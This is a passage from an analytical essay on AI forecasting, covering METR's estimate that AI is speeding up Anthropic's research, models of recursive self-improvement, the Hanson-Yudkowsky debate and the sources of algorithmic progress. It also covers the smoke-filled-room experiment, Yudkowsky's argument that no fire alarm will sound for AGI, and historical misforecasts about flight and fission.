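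Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be making rapid progress. METR had less reason to exaggerate. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was simply advertising its speed.

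The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AECI mostly measures tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messy work may have been slower. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if automating more research tasks was already raising the pace further. METR's team did not fully agree on how to interpret the evidence.

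If the pace stays at twice the old rate, work that would have taken 20 years takes 10. At 1.3 times the old rate it takes about 15 years, and at three times a little under seven. These differences matter a lot for planning, but none of these speedups would bring a distant goal within a year unless the pace kept rising.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must be speeding up far more than twofold. Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If compute used to contribute only a third, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

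Better methods, in turn, require both researchers' labour and computers for their experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, in the sense that the rate of improvement is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the rate with the same computers therefore takes nine times as much labour. She gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because researchers working at the faster pace also use up the easy ideas sooner. This is equivalent to each researcher doing about ten days of work every day.

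In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. It also had reason to distrust such reports. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, but people may still be just as bad at judging how much the tools help.

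The amount of code is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the code was as good as before, standard economic models imply that researchers got more than twice as much done. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in a model like Cotra's, eight times the code doubles a researcher's output (8^⅓ = 2). Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Kwa's figure is compatible with Cotra's ten because it is a minimum and covers an earlier period, but the gap between them shows how much the answer depends on the model.

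Cotra's formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a lack of computers. Suppose instead that a project takes ten days, five spent thinking and coding and five waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 days, which is 1.8 times as fast as before. Even infinitely fast thinking and coding would only double the pace. For the same tenfold gain, Cotra's formula gives a speedup of 3.2 times, and it has no upper limit. Researchers can reduce the waiting by choosing smaller experiments or planning them better. But if the waiting proves hard to reduce, a doubling of the pace could be close to the most that AI assistance can achieve, when it might otherwise be an early step towards much faster progress.

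METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in computers, data or ideas over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its understanding changed several times during the study, and Anthropic removed much of the analysis.

### Whether improvement can feed on itself

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Cotra points out that simply extending the recent acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. The process would speed up like this only if the systems got better at research faster than the remaining problems got harder.

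In a simple model of AI progress, a fairly small difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find determines whether progress explodes or gradually slows down. Suppose that AI does all the research, that doubling its quality also doubles the speed of the research, and that each doubling takes *k* times as much work as the one before. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year and *k* is 1.8, the next takes 0.9 years, then 0.81, and ten doublings take 6.5 years. If *k* is 2.2, each doubling takes longer than the last, and ten take about 16 years.

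The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind an explosion are implausible. Ideas tend to get harder to find. One economic study found that keeping up the growth in the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, that physical limits eventually stop any exponential growth, and that a huge increase in computing power often brings only a modest gain in performance. In the model above, these are reasons to expect *k* to be high or to rise over time.

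METR's finding is some evidence against his view, because progress at Anthropic accelerated while training compute grew no faster. But one year of acceleration can't show that it will sustain itself, because a new tool can raise productivity once, after which problems get harder at the usual rate. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote for METR about a new paper that models how AI may speed up AI research, and whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. That depends on quantities that are hard to measure from outside a company, such as how far labour can replace experiments.

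In September 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was, since by his reading OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on tasks taken from real research. METR saw internal models that Naam could not, which is a fair reply on the speed of progress at Anthropic. It is a weaker reply on autonomous research, where METR also found that AI was mainly assisting people. Naam's test is still a good one because, if the feedback is strong, models should soon do much better at choosing and carrying out whole research projects, as well as at writing code for them.

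Over a century, a weak feedback loop matters much less. In the model with *k* at 2.2, where progress keeps slowing, the software still doubles in quality about 22 times by 2100, an improvement by a factor of about four million. The model is far too simple to predict this, but it shows that an argument can count strongly against an explosion in 2027 and still do little to rule out strong AI by 2100. Thorstad's argument about physical limits matters even less, since human brains already work within those limits.

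### Slow adoption and the limits of language models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the world over decades, much as earlier general technologies did. Like Sarma and colleagues, they treat a new capability and its wide use as separate stages. Hospitals and banks can't safely hand important decisions to a model just because it has passed a test. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that tests measure what is easy to test. A model can pass the bar exam long before it can do a lawyer's job, because the two are very different.

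The argument about slow adoption concerns what happens after a capability exists, so it isn't evidence that strong AI is far away. AI companies can also use a new model for their own research before anyone else has access to it, as Anthropic does. Slow adoption could delay the effects on jobs by decades, and perhaps give society longer to prepare, but even a delay of thirty or forty years would leave time for them to appear before 2100. The warning about tests is the bigger problem for forecasts that strong AI will arrive soon, because METR's horizons and Anthropic's index both depend mostly on work that is easy to check.

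Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, makes a more basic objection, calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In his view, predicting text doesn't give a system the ability to plan by imagining the results of different actions, or a reliable understanding of the physical world, which children learn by watching and acting. He has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an uncorrectable mistake, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is about 37% (0.999^1000), and for 5,000 steps it is less than 1%.

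The growth of time horizons is good evidence against the argument about errors. Agents now finish tasks with very many steps, which they could hardly do unless they made fewer mistakes or noticed and corrected them. Developers also now go beyond text prediction by training models to carry out tasks and rewarding them for success. The point about the physical world is harder to answer with METR's evidence, because software tasks involve so little of it. Even if strong AI doesn't have to repair a boiler, it has to do the intellectual work of people who understand how physical things like boilers behave.

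LeCun's objection is the one that could still matter over a century, though he thinks human-level AI is possible and is working on another way to build it. If language models stall and researchers need a new idea, today's trends won't help much in predicting when they will find one. The best remaining guide might be something like Davidson's estimate from seventy years of failed attempts, which gave a 17% chance by 2100. That is far below what most forecasters now expect, but still above the 10% needed to support the timing claim.

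## How research with no plan for general intelligence could still produce it

In his estimate, Davidson treats the last seventy years as one attempt to build strong AI, but for most of that time few AI researchers were trying to build it. They worked on chess, translation, speech recognition or machines that read postcodes. Whether that work brought strong AI any closer depends on whether general ability can come out of research with other aims.

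People who expect this often call the research "gradual and unfocused". The phrase combines three claims:

- Progress is the sum of many small gains by many groups.
- Abilities appear that nobody designed.
- Few researchers aim at general intelligence.

### Brains have simple parts too

Tomasik began as a sceptic. As a student in about 2007 he thought AI programs were "just a bunch of hacks" and that machine learning was statistics under a more exciting name. He changed his mind when he learned more about the brain, which also seemed to consist of separate algorithms, many of them as "dumb" close up as the ones he had dismissed. His argument goes roughly like this:

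1. A brain combines many parts, each of which does something fairly simple.
2. Narrow AI programs are simple in much the same way.
3. So narrow AI differs from a brain in degree, and enough narrow work, joined in the right ways, could produce broad AI.

Joining specialised systems in the right ways is the difficult part. A chess program, a translator and a route planner on the same computer can't organise a wedding. That requires realising, for example, that the bride's grandmother can't climb stairs, and that this affects the venue, the seating and the transport. Evolution joined the brain's parts without a plan, but engineers can't infer from that how long they will need.

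Starting from a complete theory of intelligence may not be any easier. Tomasik mentions AIXI, a mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an ideal general intelligence. It would need an astronomical amount of computation, so anyone using it would have to look for approximations and shortcuts. So even a project with a plan would spend much of its time on small practical improvements.

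### A few insights or thousands

The economist Robin Hanson drew a similar conclusion from the history of tools. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued online about whether one small AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

One of Hanson's examples was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its own tools to improve them further, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved them, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

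He expected the same of AI. In a post that Tomasik quotes, Hanson wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable *architecture*, the overall design of a system, do hugely better than another, and that getting many details right mattered more. In *How Different AGI Software*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared AGI with a nation. One invention can make a washing machine company rich, but it barely changes the output of a whole country, because a country does so many different things. AGI would have to be competent at almost every mental task in an economy, so Hanson expected it to come from a great many teams that shared their work.

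Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find a few deep insights that improved many abilities at once. He saw support for this in AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that became better at Go than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he argued that Hanson's view implied a need for many components from many companies, and that AlphaGo Zero was much simpler. He thought that if nobody else could build it, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's skill at using known ideas, or both.

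Hanson replied that one program for one game is weak evidence of what a broad system needs, and that the human brain, which is very complicated, is better evidence. The evidence from games is also mixed. A commenter on Hanson's post described the program that won a challenge to beat the best human players of Arimaa, a board game. It had gained about 400 rating points in a year. A couple of changes brought about 80 points each, a few brought 25 to 35, and many small ones made up the rest. Two changes may therefore have supplied 40% of the gain, which gives Yudkowsky some support, while the many smaller changes give Hanson some.

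The success of language models has since undercut predictions by both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson admired Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand for decades, and he expected serious AI projects to import that knowledge, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Instead, developers let their models learn it from ordinary text. Yudkowsky had played down the idea that old methods might succeed with much more computing power, which is close to what happened. The review gives Hanson a slight edge overall, though several commenters favored Yudkowsky. They also disagreed about what made GPT-4 better than GPT-3. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described its advantage as a hundred little things, while one commenter thought the main difference was a lot more compute.

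In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a third answer. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, but that general methods using more computation had then beaten them. If Sutton is right, training does the joining that Tomasik expected people to do, which makes a plan even less necessary. Developers can get a system to work without understanding intelligence if they have a method that improves with scale and enough money to scale it up.

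### Twenty gains of 15%

Hanson's view has some simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose that twenty groups each find a change that makes training 15% more efficient, so that a given amount of compute does the work of 1.15 times as much. None of these changes would make the news. But a developer who adopts all twenty gets

1.15^20 ≈ 16.4

A group that keeps its own discovery secret and ignores the others gets only 1.15. The developer gains by combining published work, and nobody has to coordinate the research for that to happen.

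Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether language models had improved this way. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same result. In most cases, the compute needed less than doubled.

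They found much larger gains when they compared two kinds of network. Before 2017, most language models were *LSTMs*, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. The *Transformer*, which researchers at Google introduced that year, can compare every word in a passage directly with the others. In small experiments it needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The advantage grew with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the largest budgets of 2023:

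| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency by 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Combined | About 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage gains count equally, the Transformer supplied 72% of the total gain, and the two largest changes together supplied 88%. By this account, Yudkowsky was much closer than Hanson to being right about how unevenly the gains are distributed.

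However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, and they ran no experiments on data.

Data may matter more than any of the smaller changes to the models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han combined seven public recipes for building a model with seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on these combinations and tested them on fairly easy questions. Better text had made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their series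 starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so this doesn't contradict the finding about LSTMs. The improvements in data look more like Hanson's many small insights. People learned to remove duplicates and advertising, to extract text from web pages more cleanly, and to train one model to select good training text for another.

Both experiments also show that gains don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues expected their changes to give a combined gain of 21.7 times but measured only 7.9, presumably because some of the changes solved the same problem. Patel and Han's separate gains multiply to 44, but they measured a combined improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. On a logarithmic scale, each result is about 70% of what multiplication predicts. If the twenty gains of 15% overlapped as much, they would come to about 7 (16.4^0.7) instead of 16.

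Small gains matter even less when compared with the growth in compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It estimated that methods shared across the field had made training 7.5 times as efficient, while the compute behind the best model had grown about 5,000-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 37,500-fold increase, of which compute supplied about 81% on a logarithmic scale. This fits the paper's finding that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance among the leading models. Compute mattered less for smaller models, and the amount major developers needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50.

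These figures may understate how much methods matter now. The models in the sample predate most of the recent work on reasoning, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute. Published estimates of the yearly improvement in training efficiency range from 1.1 to 300 times, so no single estimate deserves much weight.

"The sum of many small gains" is therefore at best half right as a description of language models. Most of the progress came from spending on computers, and one new design contributed more than all the smaller changes to the models combined. But a large insight can be just as unplanned as a small one, and most of the people whose work made language models possible weren't trying to build a mind. The inventors of the Transformer tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang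 to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how, before ChatGPT, factories already made nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and people had already put vast amounts of text online for their own reasons.

### Abilities nobody designed

In *pretraining*, a language model learns a single task, predicting text, but doing it well takes many abilities. To predict the total at the bottom of an invoice, a model has to add up the lines above it. Keeping track of where the pieces are helps it predict a chess player's next move from a written record of the game. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could summarise articles and translate a little, though nobody had trained it specifically for either. A year later, GPT-3 could do simple sums and pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions.

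In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases of what they called *emergent abilities*, which were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tests the small models did no better than chance, and then scores rose steeply beyond a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied a year later that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the tests. Suppose that an answer has ten digits and earns a point only if all ten are right:

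| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model can improve steadily while its score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that abilities appear suddenly. But steady improvement doesn't show that anybody designed those abilities, since a model that learns arithmetic gradually still learns it by being trained to predict text.

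Developers can forecast how well a model will predict text much better than they can forecast what it will be able to do as a result. In November 2026 OpenAI published scores for its models' *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. A lower score is better. Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

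The same figures also show the limits of the claim. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity as GPT-4, despite coming almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came almost entirely from work after pretraining, including the shift to reasoning models. Perplexity has been improving again since GPT-5.3. The test used only a small amount of text, and differences in how the models divide up text may distort the comparison.

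Much of the later training is deliberate. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* described an industry that hires specialists to produce examples for one skill after another. Lawyers write realistic securities filings, consultants draft market research, and experts in word processing turn old documents into polished files. Each skill takes at least hundreds of people, who also write the marking schemes. Companies do this partly because models need so many examples. Leading models learn from tens or hundreds of trillions of words, while a person hears and reads about 200 million by adulthood.

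This is surprisingly close to what Tomasik imagined in 2014. People work on narrow skills separately, and training combines those skills in one network. It also gives some idea of how many people a brute-force approach would need. If there are 1,000 intellectual occupations with 20 distinct skills each, and every skill needs 300 experts, covering them all would take six million experts, a large but not impossible number. Many skills overlap, so the real figure could be much lower.

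A machine built this way might still not be strong AI. A good employee who joins a new firm learns procedures that no expert wrote down, and nobody can prepare examples of work that doesn't exist yet. If models can't learn much without large numbers of examples, adding skills one by one will leave gaps wherever the work changes. The evidence so far doesn't show whether practice on enough different skills teaches a model to learn new ones, or whether developers need a better way for it to learn.

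### One machine or a network of services

General intelligence might come from many specialized systems working together, even if no single one is general. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described such a future, with many AI services that each do a limited job. To develop a drug, for example, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and a third plan the trials. The collection as a whole is general because it includes services that develop new services, which it uses when a task arrives that no existing service can do.

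Such a network could count as strong AI, because the definition doesn't require all the work to happen in one program. Companies could build one without intending to. Each would add a service because customers wanted it, and perhaps nobody would notice which addition made the network general.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo, by contrast, thought that even if a general intelligence could exist, specialised machines would easily beat it in the market, so nobody would have much use for it. Modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and machines have taken over mental work one operation at a time, beginning with arithmetic. A calculator can only do sums, but no general thinker can compete with it at them.

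He was right about calculators, and language models now often pass arithmetic to ordinary programs. But his argument leaves out the cost of building the specialists. Suppose an office has 1,000 kinds of task, each of which comes up a few times a year, and a program for each would cost $100,000. Together the programs would cost $100 million, far more than the office could save. A general model that cost $1 billion to develop and served a million offices would cost each of them $1,000, plus running costs. Specialists make more sense for tasks that come up constantly, but a general model can be the cheaper way to handle many rare ones. It also saves someone from having to decide which specialist to use.

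AI products in 2026 combine the two approaches. Second Thoughts describes "agent harnesses" such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which break a large project into smaller tasks and give each to a model. This division of labour resembles Drexler's, except that the same general model can do most of the tasks. Such products are evidence against Szabo's claim that the market has no use for generality, although today's models fall short of the general intelligence he had in mind.

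Another of his objections has held up better. He argued that a machine can learn by trial and error only where it has an accurate simulation to practise in, and that people can't simulate most of the real world well enough. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the news site Transformer in July 2026, reported that artificial training data worked fairly well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, mastered chess in four hours because the rules of chess provide a perfect simulation of the game, but nobody has such a simulation for managing a hospital. Research that follows the easiest gains may therefore produce AI systems that are brilliant at mathematics and programming long before it produces one that is a competent manager, unless the systems that can program find a way round the problem.

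### From a fringe aim to a company goal

When Tomasik wrote in 2014, most AI researchers had no interest in building a general intelligence. Some did, including serious researchers. In 2017 Seth Baum surveyed projects that stated AGI as their aim, and McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum updated the survey in 2020. Both surveys found dozens of projects around the world, many of them small. These counts are only a rough guide to effort, because a hobbyist and DeepMind each count as one project. They also leave out any group that was making important progress without mentioning AGI, which is the kind of work this argument is about.

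DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence", and OpenAI made AGI the subject of its charter. The aim is now even more ambitious. Transformer quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic as saying that the takeoff towards fully automated AI research "is happening", and Altman wrote in 2025 of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. The claim that few researchers aim at general intelligence may still be true of the field as a whole, but it is plainly false of the companies that matter most.

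The money has become just as concentrated. Second Thoughts estimates that only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead of the rest. Mertens and colleagues think that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. Hanson expected many teams, with no one far in front. There are still many teams, and Dwarkesh Podcast reports that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best private ones. But some of these models keep up by training on the leaders' output, so they aren't all independent sources of progress.

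AI developers know that a larger training run will probably produce a better model, but they still have no theory for predicting which run, if any, will produce strong AI. The builders of the atomic bomb, by contrast, could work out from physics roughly how much uranium they needed. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, some models were over 40 times as compute-efficient as others, measured by how much more compute the less efficient models would have needed to match the others' performance. Part of that spread is deliberate, since developers tune models for different purposes, but part probably reflects experiments that worked better or worse than expected.

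Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, thinks researchers will soon experiment more. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026. He runs a company that has raised $3 billion to do research, so he has an interest in making this prediction. If he is right, the next advance as large as the Transformer could come from almost anywhere, including from someone working on another problem. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that such an advance may look unimpressive in a small experiment, as the Transformer did compared with its later results. A small group could therefore make the discovery without learning how good it was.

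Unfocused research on its own would therefore probably be slower than the present race, but over a century it might still be enough, because today's expensive experiments will get cheaper. Suppose the large companies gave up tomorrow and left the field to universities and hobbyists. If the computing power a dollar buys kept growing tenfold every 6.7 years, a training run that costs half a billion dollars now would cost about $500 in 40 years. By the late 2060s a student could afford to repeat the largest run of 2025 and add four decades of other people's small improvements. That price trend may not last, and some of those improvements would need to be good ones.

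## Why no single event makes everyone take notice

If strong AI can come from many separate, uncoordinated improvements, outsiders have no obvious moment to start preparing for it. They have to judge a long series of ambiguous signs while surrounded by other people doing the same. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are slow to act on an ambiguous sign when nobody around them seems worried.

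### A room filling with smoke

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students at Columbia University sat in a waiting room and filled in a questionnaire. After a few minutes the psychologists began feeding smoke into the room through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. If nobody had reported the smoke after six minutes, they ended the session.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
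|---|---|
| One student | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| Three students, none of whom knew about the smoke | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |

The nine students who stayed with the actors coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but kept working on the questionnaire, according to the psychologists' description quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*.

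The 38% counts groups, so it understates how much company changed people's behaviour. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, the chance that at least one would report it was

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

A group figure of 38% corresponds to a chance of only about 15% per person, a fifth of the figure for people alone. Eight groups is a small sample, but the difference is much too large to be luck.

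The usual explanation is *pluralistic ignorance*. Each person is unsure about the smoke and tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* also lists *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people feel less need to act when somebody else could. This effect probably matters more when a stranger is in trouble than when everyone is breathing the smoke.

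Grace (2021), in a long essay on the experiment and AI, quotes the psychologists' account of how the students explained themselves afterwards. Those who had stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They didn't describe themselves as afraid of looking silly, and nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. So company may change what people believe about a danger as well as what they dare to do about it, and they may not notice its effect.

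People can respond differently in real emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places, where at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were present. A street fight is much less ambiguous than smoke from a vent. A larger crowd also has more people who might act first. If ten bystanders each have a 21% chance of acting, there is a 90% chance that at least one will. In a whole society, somebody nearly always raises the alarm, as several people did about AI decades ago, but it is less certain that everyone else will follow.

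### The argument that no alarm will sound

Yudkowsky had written about the smoke experiment in an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*. In 2017 he applied it to AI, in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People often hold back from acting on a danger because they fear looking foolish, though they think of this feeling as uncertainty about the danger.
2. A fire alarm removes the fear by making it acceptable for everyone to leave at once.
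3. Nothing short of strong AI itself will do this for AI, because people will disagree about what every earlier sign means.
4. So anyone who waits for an agreed sign will wait until it is too late to do much.

Most fire alarms are false, so smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is. Yet people who stay seated when they see smoke will leave when an alarm rings. Yudkowsky concluded that the alarm's main function is to create *common knowledge*. Everyone knows that it is ringing, and everyone knows that everyone else knows, so nobody loses face by walking out.

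For the third step, he pointed out that an impressive result always has two explanations. IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion in 1997 showed some progress in AI, but also that chess needed less general intelligence than people had supposed. An online guide, *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, lists other abilities that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including playing Go, creating art and driving cars. Machines gained these abilities without producing wide agreement that AGI was close.

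Yudkowsky also doubted that experts could tell which advances were near and which were far off. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was a long way off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other a high score on *Winograd schemas*, short puzzles in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored 50% to 60%, and the expert was confident they would not reach 80% or 90% by the end of the two years. Within months, one system had reached about 70%. The forecast seems to have held narrowly. The best systems still scored around 70% in early 2019 but passed 90% later that year.

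The timing of a breakthrough depends on what the leading group knows, and most experts are outside that group. They estimate how far away a breakthrough is by how hard the work feels with their own tools. This part of the argument still holds, since most experts have no access to the unreleased models that METR took into account at Anthropic.

To support the last step, Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien fleet due to land in thirty years, nobody would suggest waiting until it was closer. Yudkowsky also asked people who feel too uncertain to act to imagine that the whole world agreed on a 50% chance of AGI by some date and on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, he argued, uncertainty about the date is not what stops them.

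The panel's silence is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it shows that two-year forecasts are hard, and that is just as much a problem for anyone who is sure AGI is near. Yudkowsky accepted this and did not claim to know that AGI was near. The social side of his argument is also out of date. He imagined one scenario in which people would feel able to say "maybe ten years" only when the signs had become blatant, very shortly before the end. By 2026 researchers and the heads of AI companies were saying this openly, so either the end is very close or the embarrassment was easier to overcome than he thought.

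### Flight, fission and the forecasts that people remember

Yudkowsky argued from history that even inventors have failed to see their own inventions coming. He wrote that Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and that the brothers flew two years later.

The remark comes from Wilbur himself, who told the story in a November 1908 speech to a French flying club to explain why he no longer made predictions. Later accounts differ, and in one he said a thousand years. In every version, he made the remark after a bad summer in which the brothers' new glider had produced far less lift than they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and found out what was wrong. The forecast is poor evidence of what Wilbur would have said after careful thought, because he made it while discouraged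 and just before the work that proved it wrong.

Outsiders had even less evidence. On 8 December 1903 an aircraft built by Samuel Langley, with money from the US War Department, fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights flew nine days later. A few newspapers printed garbled reports, and in May 1904 the brothers invited journalists to watch them in a field near Dayton, Ohio, but engine trouble kept the machine on the ground. The first detailed eyewitness account of their flights appeared in January 1905, in a magazine for beekeepers. Most people were convinced only when Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans in August 1908, almost five years after the first flight. The brothers were partly responsible, since they stopped flying from late 1905 until 1908 while they looked for buyers and guarded their design.

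The case of nuclear fission is more complicated than Yudkowsky's summary. He wrote that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. According to his colleague Leo Szilard, Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if you might die of it. By March 1939, tests by Fermi's group and by Szilard's had both found that splitting uranium releases the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Fermi gave the idea a 10% chance and checked it within weeks, which was not much of a mistake. Yudkowsky also recalled that Fermi later said useful fission power was fifty years off, but Yudkowsky had lost the source.

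Ernest Rutherford's case is similar. In September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was discussing the method of the day, firing particles at atoms and hoping for a hit, and he was right that it would always use more energy than it released. He missed the possibility that one split atom could set off the next. Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and, by his own account, thought of the chain reaction within weeks. Rutherford himself had reportedly advised a senior British official in private to keep an eye on the subject.

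All these stories are about technologies that worked, and people remember them because the experts look foolish. Suppose that flight had a 2% chance of arriving in any given year. The average wait would then be fifty years, and it would still be fifty years on the day before the first flight. The chance of arrival within the next two years would be

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

So among 25 technologies with the same odds, each correctly forecast to be fifty years away on average, about one would arrive within two years of the forecast. Finding that early arrival afterwards doesn't show that experts are usually wrong.

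Experts have also often been too optimistic about new technology. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research, said he was 90% certain that a machine called ZETA had achieved fusion, but his laboratory withdrew the claim a few months later. No fusion power station has yet supplied electricity to the public. Simon and Minsky made the same mistake in their early forecasts of human-level AI.

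These failures weaken the suggestion that great inventions usually take experts by surprise, but they don't make an agreed sign any more likely. After ZETA, people had good reason to doubt the next fusion announcement, even if it might turn out to be true.

### How people act without an alarm

Grace agreed that there might never be a fire alarm for AGI, but she denied that people need one. Groups more often deal with danger by talking. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Their worry grows or fades as they compare what they have found, although embarrassment slows the process.

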